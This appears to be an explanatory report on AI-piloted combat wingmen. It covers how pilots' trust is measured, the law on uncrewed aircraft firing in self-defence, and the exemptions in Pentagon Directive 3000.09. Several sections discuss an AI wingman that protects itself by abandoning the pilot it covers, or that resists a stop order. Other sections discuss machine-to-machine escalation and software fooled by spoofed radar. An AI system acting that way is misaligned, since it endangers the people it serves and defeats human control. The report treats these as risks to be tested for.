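A pilot over-trusts the agent when *P_trust* > *P_man* > *P_auto*, and under-trusts it when *P_trust* < *P_man* < *P_auto*. Suppose a pilot would win 60 per cent of fights from a certain position (*P_man*) and the agent would win 40 per cent (*P_auto*). If the pilot believes the agent would win 80 per cent (*P_trust*), the pilot leaves it in control and loses more often. A mistaken estimate doesn't count as over-trust if it doesn't change the decision, as when the pilot believes the agent would win 80 per cent and it would actually win 65.

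Researchers cannot measure *P_trust* directly, so they look for signs of it. They can ask pilots, usually with a questionnaire after the flight. But a pilot who has just come through a fight safely may remember being more confident than they were, and test pilots who helped develop an agent may want it to do well.

Researchers can also count how often pilots take over. Makers of self-driving cars track the miles between such interventions, and Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, suggested that the Air Force track flight hours in the same way. He cited an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to show that it was at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The Air Force had one or two suitable aircraft and very few flight hours, so he wanted to convert whole squadrons of crewed aircraft for testing. Even with more hours, a low count would not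 always indicate trust, because a pilot may leave a poor agent in control while busy with something else.

A third sign is where pilots look. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, studied nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot managed a wider mission while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight, and the researchers recorded how often the pilot looked back to check on the agent. Pilots may check rarely because they trust the agent or because the other task leaves no time to look, and they may check often because they distrust it or because a dogfight is hard to ignore.

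Bodily signals such as heart rate and sweating can be measured continuously and are hard to fake. DARPA's researchers recorded them with cockpit sensors in L-29 training jets. But a hard turn also makes the heart work harder, whether the pilot or the AI is flying, and workload rises and falls during a fight. Researchers could mistake effort for fear if they don't know which phases of combat manoeuvring raise workload. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a thesis, investigates this question.

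Highland and colleagues combined measures of pilots' interventions, gaze and workload, and checked them against what the pilots said. They found possible signs of trust that a computer could track during the flight, but could not yet tell whether a pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or about right. For that, they would also need to know how good the agent was in that situation. Taylor tried to show pilots an estimate of this in a virtual-reality cockpit, as a percentage chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, but found it hard to compute reliably.

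The same gap affects attempts to improve trust. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention during live combat manoeuvres, with simulated agents apparently in control. With the system on, pilots did better at their other tasks, had a lower workload and trusted the agents more. The extra trust was an improvement only if they had previously trusted the agents too little. As Taylor points out, a system that calibrates trust must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the aircraft less.

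### Trust during a flight

A single trust score also doesn't show how much trust a pilot needs at each moment. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 on a two-seat light aeroplane that could fly itself from gate to gate. Two test pilots and three engineers went through cockpit videos and flight data from their own tests and rated their trust in the software from 0 to 1. They also estimated a threshold, the level of trust they needed to leave the software in control. They took over when the threshold rose above their trust.

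While the aircraft taxied, the threshold was very low, though a pilot sometimes took over out of impatience because the software drove so gently. The threshold rose during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disconnected the software, and was highest during landing. In cruise, trust grew slowly as the software held its course more precisely than the pilot could. Yet when a test required deliberately rocking the aircraft, pilots accepted larger and faster movements if they were flying it themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control.

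The study describes five people who had worked on the aircraft, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recorded trust at the time. The participants based their ratings partly on when they had disconnected the software and where they had held their hands, so the ratings can't independently explain those actions. Still, the pattern suggests a problem for autonomous wingmen, because a pilot may build up trust over hours of uneventful formation flying but need far more of it when a missile is in the air.

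### Learning how an AI teammate works

Training might prepare a pilot for that moment. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared ways of introducing people to an AI teammate. They recruited 60 students and staff from a university, nearly all of whom had played video games regularly at some time. In a simulated reconnaissance mission, each participant flew one aircraft while rule-based software flew another. Together they had to identify targets, which was safe, and the targets' weapons, which required flying within the weapons' range. One group of 20 first read a six-page description of the software, another practised with it for a round, and the third learned only the commands.

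All three groups then played four rounds and scored about the same, averaging 1,287 points after reading, 1,295 after practice and 1,275 with neither. Their tactics differed more. The software's aircraft could take more damage, and the groups that had read or practiced were more likely than the third to send it to identify weapons. Many who had read the description gave it all the dangerous work. That kept their own aircraft safe but stopped them from earning the highest scores, because the software could not identify every weapon in time by itself.

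In its automatic mode, the software used a simple self-preserving tactic, deciding whether to go near weapons based partly on how much damage it had taken and how many hostile targets were nearby. Most participants found the formulas behind this mode too complex to use during play, and six people who had no practice round were reluctant to try it because they didn't understand it. All the groups spent most of their time in a mode that let them decide whether the software should look for weapons.

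Bowers and colleagues tested understanding with three questions about which targets the software would choose, whether it would make detours and which area it would search first. The prepared groups did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the questions covered when the software would avoid danger to protect itself, so a participant could have answered all three correctly without knowing this.

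An earlier simulator study, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues' *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* (2024), shows that such caution can slow missions. An AI pilot that steered around enemy ships by itself took less damage than one that relied on a human to intervene, and the team's results were more predictable, but missions took longer. Participants adjusted their trust when the AI failed, but a fighter pilot might have only one chance to learn from a wingman's failure.

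### Software that takes control to save the pilot

Pilots have already learned to trust software that takes over in an emergency. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) pulls an F-16 up when it is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have passed out or become disoriented. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* reports that the Air Force introduced Auto-GCAS in 2014, and compares Have Remy to it. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides dating from 2017, records "fierce resistance" from pilots during the development of Auto-GCAS. It also records four confirmed saves.

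Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about what had led them to trust the system. Avoiding false alarms mattered most. The designers had ranked three principles: first, do no harm to the pilot or aircraft; second, do not interfere with the mission; and third, avoid a collision. They put avoiding a collision last, even though it was the system's purpose, because pilots can switch the system off and would do so if it kept interrupting them.

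To find out what counted as an interruption, engineers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up at their own limit of comfort. From the results, they worked out the latest moment at which a pilot would still find an automatic pull-up annoying. The time between that moment and the last chance to avoid the ground is called the nuisance budget. For example, if pilots stop objecting two seconds before impact becomes unavoidable, the software has two seconds to act without annoying them.

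The test pilots also knew that the system was designed to prevent up to 98 per cent of past accidents of this kind, and had seen it work in trials. Two arrows on their display moved together as a pull-up approached, so the pull-up did not surprise them. The manoeuvre, a wings-level climb at 5 g, was the one they would have flown themselves. By that standard, the turn that lifted Have Remy's crew out of their seats would be hard to trust, even if it was the best way to avoid the missile.

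These opinions come from 15 test pilots, who had seen far more of the system than an ordinary squadron pilot would. The U.S. Air Force's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a planned four-year study of operational pilots. Lyons and colleagues also warn that a pilot who expects the system to save them may fly more recklessly.

### Trusting a wingman's priorities

Auto-GCAS saves the pilot by saving the aircraft, so the two goals never conflict. The same was true in Have Remy. In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, said the jet had responded in a way "to keep the pilot alive and preserve the aircraft". He added that an uncrewed aircraft could use the same kind of evasion. With an uncrewed wingman, however, the pilot would be in a different aircraft, and preserving the wingman could put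 that pilot in danger. Have Remy could not reveal such a conflict, because its agents had no task to return to and nobody else to protect.

People easily extend their trust from one skill to another. In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A for about an hour during a dogfight. He told the Associated Press afterwards that he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. The ride showed how well the AI could fly, which is poor evidence of how well it would choose a target or whether it would stay with a human pilot under fire.

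Suppose, with invented figures, that a wingman covers a pilot on 100 missions. It stays on all 90 missions where no one fires at it, but leaves on eight of the ten where it comes under attack. A pilot who expects it to stay 92 per cent of the time is right on average, but under attack it stays only 20 per cent of the time. If the pilot would have a 50 per cent chance of getting through such an attack by turning back or using their own jammer, relying on the wingman is over-trust by Taylor's definition. The usual measures would not reveal this beforehand, because on the 90 quiet missions the pilot would have no reason to intervene, look over or worry.

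Designers could adapt the ranking used for Auto-GCAS so that a wingman would first avoid endangering the crewed aircraft, then keep doing its task, and only then protect itself. It would wait as long as it safely could before evading, much as Auto-GCAS waits to pull up. Auto-GCAS pilots could feel when a pull-up came too early, but a pilot in a separate aircraft may not know that their wingman has broken off too early until enemy radar detects them.

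Researchers would have to test for this deliberately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* describes a simulation in which 13 experienced fighter pilots monitored four CCAs for errors, with an unreliable aircraft in four of the six scenarios. A similar experiment could include a wingman that flies perfectly until a missile threatens it, then leaves the pilot behind. Before each attack, the researchers would ask the pilots whether they expected the wingman to stay.

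## Whether an uncrewed aircraft may fire to save itself

A wingman that is threatened while covering a pilot could also shoot at the radar. In a war it would seldom need to rely on self-defence, because an enemy's air-defence radar is a lawful target whether or not it has threatened anyone. In peacetime, self-defence is usually the only lawful ground for firing on another country's forces, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers an uncrewed aircraft.

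Wingmen may well meet hostile radars before a war begins. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys cites Paul Scharre's prediction that countries normally reluctant to use autonomous weapons would be more likely to send them into a crisis, to keep soldiers out of danger. Armed wingmen would then fly near nervous radar crews while both governments were still trying to avoid war.

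### The US Standing Rules of Engagement

The Standing Rules of Engagement are the baseline orders on the use of force for US forces abroad. Just Security reports that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, first published them in 1994. The current edition took effect in June 2005, according to the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020). In March 2026, after Secretary of War Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement", *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still described the 2005 edition as the core of the system. Much of that edition is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy after a freedom of information request.

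The rules allow force in self-defence against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated. It includes force that directly impedes the mission of US forces. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of such force. Commanders judge whether force is imminent from everything they know at the time, and "imminent" "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

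The rules distinguish four kinds of self-defence:

- National self-defence protects the United States, its forces and, in some circumstances, its citizens, their property and US commercial assets.
- Collective self-defence protects designated foreign forces and foreign citizens. Only the President or the defence secretary may authorise it.
- Unit self-defence is a commander's right and duty to defend the unit and other US forces in the vicinity.
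- Individual self-defence lets members of the armed forces defend themselves and US forces nearby, though their commander may limit it.

When time permits, US forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. Under the rules, force counts as necessary for as long as the hostile act or hostile intent continues. The force used should be enough to respond decisively, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the situation requires.

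An uncrewed wingman is not a member of the armed forces, so individual self-defence cannot cover it. Unit self-defence belongs to a commander. Even if these rules are read generously, the aircraft has no right of its own to self-defence. The dispute is about whether a commander may have it fire to save itself.

### Whether "self" means people

In *The Problematic Nexus*, John Klein argued that the "self" in unit self-defence means a person or people, not equipment. Klein was a US Navy officer writing in about 2003, when the only armed drone in US service was a modified Predator. In his example, an unknown missile radar tracks a crewed aircraft in peacetime. The crew may attack the site straight away, because the tracking shows hostile intent. They may also attack it if their first warning is an approaching missile. Klein concluded that neither event justifies firing if the aircraft is uncrewed,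 because nobody is in physical danger.

Klein allowed two exceptions. A strategically important uncrewed aircraft, such as one that could attack and collect signals for long periods in any weather, might count as a national asset and qualify for national self-defence. Commanders could also list an aircraft as mission-essential equipment in the rules for a particular operation, so that it could protect itself and friendly forces could protect it. He wanted armed drones listed this way until factories could produce them in significant numbers.

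That second exception makes a wingman's permission to fire depend on how many the air force has. With a dozen, it could plausibly call each one essential, but not with 1,000. Wingmen would lose that permission as they became easier to replace, which fits Arkin's argument that expendable machines should show restraint. But wingmen are expensive, so commanders might be slow to take them off the list.

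Klein acknowledged that his reading was debatable, and he was working from the 2000 edition. The newer edition didn't settle the matter. Herb Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, pointed out in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense* (2016) that a US military aircraft may have the right to destroy a fire-control radar, the kind that guides weapons, when the radar illuminates it. He asked whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority. Lin had no opinion on the answer, though he was sure it depended on circumstances. He expected that the military would have to interpret or rewrite its rules as drones became common.

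Lin's drone at least had an operator who could make the decision. With an autonomous wingman, a commander might have to make it before take-off, without knowing which radar would lock on or why.

### The case for defending state property

The opposing view is that a military aircraft belongs to a state and acts for it, so an attack on it is an attack on the state's forces, whether or not anyone is aboard. The wording of the 2005 rules gives this view some support, because the definition of a hostile act does not require danger to a person. A battery that shoots down a jamming wingman impedes the mission even if it injures nobody.

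The enclosure on space operations supports it more directly. Satellites have no crew, yet the rules allow force to defend them. The rules make the head of US Strategic Command responsible for protecting satellites, but any commander who controls one may take passive measures, such as moving it, turning it or switching it off. If force is necessary, the preferred effects are local, temporary and reversible. Under the same approach, a wingman could evade freely, and jamming a radar would be preferable to destroying it. But satellites are scarce and strategically important, so Klein could accept their defence as an exception for national assets.

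Lawyers also disagree about where unit self-defence comes from. Charles Trumbull argues in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* that it is a separate right under customary international law. He rejects the view of Yoram Dinstein and Hans Boddens Hosang that a unit exercises its state's right of self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. Part of his argument is that international law separately recognises a soldier's right to protect themselves and others from attack.

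The dispute affects drones, although Trumbull was not writing about them. If unit self-defence comes from people's right to protect their lives, it is hard to extend to an uncrewed aircraft. The lack of a crew matters much less if the unit acts for the state. But a government that relied on the state's right would have to report each shot fired on that basis to the UN Security Council. It would also face the International Court of Justice's narrow interpretation of that right, which might not cover the loss of one small aircraft.

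Opinio Juris' *Unit Self-Defence* (2014) argues instead that unit self-defence is only a concept in rules of engagement, based on law but with no legal standing of its own. A military could then define it to include uncrewed aircraft, as long as the underlying law permitted the shot. The post also notes that US commanders have a duty to defend their units and may have to answer for failing to do so. Extending the definition to wingmen could therefore make a commander feel obliged to kill a radar crew to save an uncrewed aircraft.

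A broad right might also invite abuse. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Col. Gary Corn argues that the Standing Rules wrongly apply the law of national self-defence to units and individuals. He thinks this mistake and years of counter-insurgency have led US forces to confuse self-defence with offensive targeting. Wingmen could make the confusion worse. An air force that wanted to destroy a radar could send a wingman towards it, wait for the radar to lock on to the aircraft, and call the strike self-defence.

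The question was still under discussion in 2021, when the *Naval Law Review* published an article by Lt. Cmdr. Lucianna Stamper on whether states can use force to defend unmanned systems. The public text of the Standing Rules does not settle it. Its guidance on air operations mentions unmanned aerial vehicles only as possible targets. Under that guidance, US forces should consider whether an airborne object is an unmanned aerial vehicle before firing at it. Secret rules for particular regions or missions may go further.

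### One radar lock, three aircraft

Suppose there is no war, and the coastal radar from the earlier mission locks on to a US aircraft over international waters.

The pilot of a crewed jet has to judge whether an attack is imminent. The radar crew might only be practising, or trying to scare the jet away. If the pilot reasonably concludes that the crew is about to fire, and there is no time for a warning, the pilot may attack the radar, but only while the threat lasts.

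On Klein's reading, a wingman alone could evade, jam or leave, but it could fire only under one of his exceptions. If a state may defend its aircraft, a commander could order the shot, but would find it harder to justify than the pilot would. Trumbull notes that many countries' rules allow deadly force only when lesser means have failed or are not reasonably available. The wingman can fly away, and if that fails, the state loses an aircraft with no one aboard.

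The standard Leys uses for striking before an attack creates the same difficulty. It comes from a dispute over Britain's burning of the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, and requires a need for self-defence that leaves "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The owners of an uncrewed wingman have a choice of means more often than a pilot does, because they can choose to lose the aircraft.

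Shooting back may not save the wingman. In the earlier mission, the battery's missile needed 40 seconds to cover 40 kilometres. If the wingman fires an equally fast missile as soon as the battery launches, both missiles arrive at the same time. Turning away at 250 metres a second would gain the wingman about 13 seconds. The radar crew might also see its missile coming and switch off the radar. But for a comfortable margin, the wingman would have to fire before the battery did, when the evidence of an attack is weakest.

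For a wingman beside a crewed jet, the duty to defend other US forces in the vicinity may justify a shot. If the radar is tracking the jet, the wingman may fire even under Klein's reading, because a pilot is in danger. A lock on the wingman alone is harder to judge. Suppose the pilot is 30 kilometres behind the wingman and 70 kilometres from a battery whose missiles reach 60. If the pilot chooses to carry on towards the coast at 250 metres a second, the jet will be within range in 40 seconds. The rules' loose definition of "imminent" might cover that threat, but a lawyer could fairly reply that the pilot should turn round.

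The public definition of unit self-defence gives no distance for "vicinity" and protects only US forces, so a wingman that fired to save a British pilot might need authority for collective self-defence from the President or the defence secretary. Trumbull notes that the rules for a multinational operation can extend unit self-defence to allied troops, which would solve the problem if arranged beforehand.

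Klein did not discuss a wingman beside a crewed jet, so the last row of this table extends his reasoning.

| Aircraft under threat | Peacetime, if "self" means people | Peacetime, if a state may defend its aircraft | War, against a declared hostile force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed jet | May fire | May fire | May fire without waiting for a threat |
| Wingman alone | May evade or jam, but may fire only under Klein's exceptions | May fire if necessary and proportionate | May fire without waiting for a threat |
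| Wingman beside a crewed jet | May fire if the pilot is also in danger | May fire to protect either aircraft, if necessary and proportionate | May fire without waiting for a threat |

Under Klein's reading, a wingman may shoot only when a person is in danger. This gives a commander who wants the wingman to be able to shoot an incentive to keep a pilot close to it, which would put the pilot back into airspace the wingman was supposed to enter alone.

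In the wartime column, the right of self-defence hardly matters, because once the proper US authority has declared a force hostile, US forces may attack it without first observing a hostile act or hostile intent. They must still protect civilians, and someone must have weapon release authority. Trumbull adds that unit self-defence can matter in war when the attackers are civilians whom the law does not treat as taking part in the fighting. It would also matter if the radar belonged to a neutral country.

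### A Russian fighter and an American drone

On 14 March 2023, a Russian Su-27 fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea. The Department of War's *Russian Fighter Strikes U.S. Unmanned Aircraft* reports that Su-27s dumped fuel on the drone several times before the collision, and that US forces then had to bring it down in international waters. Moscow denied hitting it, according to Euronews' *A reckless and unprofessional act* (2023). According to a CNN opinion article (2023), the Russian pilots probably had orders to harass the drone and struck it by mistake after flying around it for more than half an hour.

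Russia complained that the drone had its transponder off and seems to have argued that it had ignored the boundaries of a Russian military zone. The Conversation's *Downing of US drone in Russian jet encounter prompts counterclaims of violations* explains that a country may watch another's territory from international airspace. Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum*, about a later case, describes broad agreement that declaring a military zone does not make it a free-fire area. But an armed drone that stays in such a zone after repeated warnings may appear to show hostile intent, so a wingman that missed or ignored the warnings could give the other side a reason to shoot first.

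The MQ-9 was unarmed, and nobody died. If it had been an armed wingman, its software might have treated the first fuel dumped on it as a hostile act. The US definition could arguably cover this, since the Russians were using physical means to disrupt the drone's mission. The wingman would then have killed a Russian pilot during the war in Ukraine for what was probably harassment. Russia would have had to respond to the death, and the United States would have had to defend a decision that no American had made at the time.

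Restraint also has a drawback, because a pilot who knows that an uncrewed aircraft will never shoot can crowd it, dump fuel on it or ram it, risking little beyond damage to their own jet. The MQ-9 also had less legal protection than a crewed aircraft. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) points out that the Russian conduct would have broken the US–Russian Incidents at Sea agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed. If the collision was an accident, it is weak evidence that restraint invites deliberate attacks, but the incident does show how aggressively pilots may fly around an uncrewed aircraft.

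Governments can discourage such behaviour without arming the drone to shoot back. The War on the Rocks article proposes that the United States and China extend their existing agreements to uncrewed systems. They could also agree on standard signals, areas closed to armed systems, and a way to show that an operator has lost control. Scenario exercises suggested that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, although uncrewed systems could themselves have a steadying effect by then. A government has less reason to retaliate when it loses a machine than when it loses a crew, provided the machine has not already killed someone.

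### Whether software could judge hostile intent

Software can detect some hostile acts fairly directly, because a missile in flight has a position and a speed. Hostile intent is harder to detect, and the Standing Rules tell commanders to use their best judgement, drawing on intelligence, politics and technical capabilities, because no list of actions will always define it. The specific signs of hostile intent in the air are secret. The public guidance on shooting at aircraft covers whether the crew might be lost or in distress, whether hijackers might have taken over and whether the pilot might be defecting, none of which a wingman's radar can measure.

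Even if software is very accurate at predicting which radar locks will lead to a launch, most of its warnings in peacetime could be false. Suppose, for illustration, that one lock in 1,000 leads to a launch, and that the software flags 99 per cent of those locks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag about ten harmless locks for each dangerous one, so if a wingman fired on every warning, 91 per cent of its attacks would be on harmless crews. If a crisis raised the rate of launches to one lock in ten, 92 per cent of the same software's warnings would be correct.

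The radar signals could be identical in both cases. The difference is how likely an attack was before the radar locked on, which commanders estimate from intelligence and politics. A wingman that has lost contact with its headquarters may be using an outdated estimate. Even with a 92 per cent probability that the radar's operators intend to fire, about one strike in twelve would hit people who did not.

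Leys opens with a case of misleading physical evidence. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, US warships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to force it to surface. The submarine had been out of contact with its command for two days, and its crew believed the Americans were trying to kill them. It carried nuclear torpedoes, which its officers could launch without asking Moscow. The launch required the consent of the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused because he did not believe the submarine was under attack. If software had been programmed to treat nearby explosions as an attack, these would have justified firing. But the crew had made the same mistake, so the case also shows the risk of relying on frightened people.

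A wingman would not be frightened, but it might face another machine that reacted just as fast. Suppose a battery's software locks on to a wingman, and the wingman responds by pointing its own targeting radar at the battery. The battery's software treats that as hostile intent and launches, the wingman fires back, and people on both sides learn of the fight after it has started. Leys compares this danger to a "flash crash", in which competing trading programs make a market collapse suddenly. An enemy could also deceive the software, for instance by imitating the signals of a neutral country's radar. Leys quotes Scharre's warning that even a robot that shoots only in self-defence could fire when people wished it had not.

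Leys still thinks that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could help countries obey the law on resorting to force and avoid unintended escalation. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, is more cautious. She finds no legal reason to exclude such weapons from self-defence in general, since their legality depends on how people program them and when people switch them on. But she advises against using them to strike before an attack, because the law on such strikes is vague and the weapons are unpredictable.

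Under Kleczkowska's rule, a wingman in peacetime could not attack a radar on its own just because the radar had locked on to it. It could evade or jam the radar while a pilot decided whether the lock showed hostile intent. The rule would have prevented most of the mistaken strikes in the calculation above, since the harmless crews never launch a missile. But radar crews would also learn that they can disrupt a wingman's mission, or drive the aircraft away, without firing.

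## The US directive on autonomy in weapons and its exemptions for defence

The Pentagon uses Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, to decide whether a wingman can fire by itself. It makes that decision years before the rules of engagement, which set when US forces may fire, apply. It issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive is internal policy, so it binds the department's own offices and commanders, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

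In June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum called for AI systems that respect the chain of command but did not specify what the update should contain. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter a week later how he would limit the risks if a hasty update shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by early December, so the 2023 text still stands.

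### How the directive classifies weapons

Under the 2023 edition of the Department of Defense directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The classes depend on what the human still has to do, so a weapon can be autonomous without using any AI.

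The word "intended" matters because it makes a weapon's class depend partly on how the military plans to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. Two identical wingmen could therefore belong to different classes if their crews had different instructions.

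CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still apply the directive's definition mainly to the drone or missile, although software that commands many of them may choose the target. If such a program on the ground marked the coastal radar and a wingman then attacked it, the wingman could pass for a semi-autonomous weapon following orders. It would not qualify under the existing text, because the target must come from an operator, which the glossary defines as a person. But someone would have to examine the whole chain of software to notice that no person chose the radar.

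### Human judgement and testing

The directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase its glossary doesn't define. The reviewers' instructions refer to judgement in planning a weapon's use as well as in employing it, which suggests that a commander who decides before take-off where, when and against what a wingman may fire could meet the requirement without seeing any of the shots.

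A Senate committee tried to make the phrase more precise in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, weapons would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

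Developers must test each weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which would include a self-preserving tactic that nobody intended a wingman to learn. Testing is compulsory even for a system with no formal survivability requirement, so an air force can't skip it just because an aircraft is cheap enough to lose.

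Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, compares the two editions clause by clause. He led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, which required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The 2023 edition requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will, which he considers softer. It is also more realistic, because no number of test flights can guarantee how a trained agent will behave in a war.

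Software changes also need testing to check that they haven't damaged critical safety features. This testing could become a heavy burden for wingmen, given how much engineers changed the X-62A's software between flights. The Pentagon's operational test office oversees much of this work, and Liang reports that the latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds.

The directive is much stricter about some self-preserving tactics than others. It requires clear procedures for switching functions off and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, so a wingman that resisted a stop order would clearly violate it. But its requirement to minimise failures is aimed at reducing "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. A wingman that fled without firing would cause no such engagement, even if it left the pilot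 badly exposed, so a test programme that satisfied the directive might never check for this behaviour.

### When communications fail

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from choosing new targets if the communications link failed. The 2023 edition drops this rule. The change may matter little, since semi-autonomous weapons by definition engage only targets an operator has selected, with or without a link.

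Autonomous weapons come under the general rule that a weapon must stop or consult its operator if it can't complete an engagement as intended. The 2012 edition applied this rule only to the time an engagement took. The 2023 edition also applies it to the area of the engagement and other limits, and Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon without limits on both time and place.

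Losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule. Suppose a commander tells a wingman to defend itself for 30 minutes inside an area 50 kilometres wide, and expects jamming throughout. The wingman loses contact after ten minutes. If it can still tell where it is and what is attacking it, it can do what the commander intended, and the rule allows it to keep fighting for the remaining 20 minutes.

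With an operator-supervised weapon, by contrast, the operator must be able to end an engagement even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read together, these definitions mean that if a pilot's veto travels over a radio link, the wingman qualifies as operator-supervised only if it stops firing when the link goes down. A more lenient reading is possible because the definition covers what a weapon is "designed" to do, and a wingman designed with a veto still fits that description when the enemy jams the link. The stricter reading fits the purpose of supervision better, but the directive doesn't expressly settle which applies.

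### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

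At the first review, the officials examine the design and the plans to check that the system leaves room for human judgement, takes account of risks to anyone who isn't a target, and has passed a preliminary legal review. At the second, they need evidence from tests, for instance that the developers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Approval covers a weapon only in roughly the form that officials reviewed. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review, an addition that Scharre calls particularly consequential. An autonomous wingman approved to fight other aircraft over open sea would need another review before it could attack missile batteries near a town. Someone will have to decide how much retraining counts as a substantial change, and even a small change to an agent's reward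 function can alter its behaviour considerably.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's 2012 edition excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 edition drops that exclusion, although a separate clause still requires each military service to carry out legal reviews. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defence secretary to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

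It is hard to know how well the review works. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, and saw no evidence that this had changed by March 2023. Later that year a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The review may have stopped some projects before they reached it, since Kahn reports that some defence leaders treated it as a barrier to developing autonomous systems. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised directive, with its flow chart and a working group to advise officials, had made the review workable without adding major limits.

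### The exemption for defending uncrewed aircraft

The 2023 edition exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The 2012 edition gave some forms of electronic attack as an example of such force, so a wingman could probably jam a radar autonomously without senior review.

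The directive has exempted supervised weapons that defend people since 2012. They may defend bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for a human to approve each shot. The 2012 edition had no comparable exemption for uncrewed vehicles, but paragraph 1.2.d.(3) of the 2023 edition exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" to defend deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous. The paragraph doesn't name aircraft, but an uncrewed aircraft is a vehicle in ordinary military usage.

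So a developer could, without the senior review, build a wingman that detects an attack on itself, chooses a target and fires, provided that the pilot can stop it. The target could be the approaching missile, the launcher, the radar or an enemy fighter, because "materiel" means military equipment. Scharre's examples of permitted targets include aircraft and vehicles, which usually have people inside. The exemption doesn't allow the wingman to select a person as a target, but it does allow it to attack a radar and kill the crew. A soldier with a shoulder-fired missile is a harder case, since the wingman could hardly hit the launcher without aiming at the soldier.

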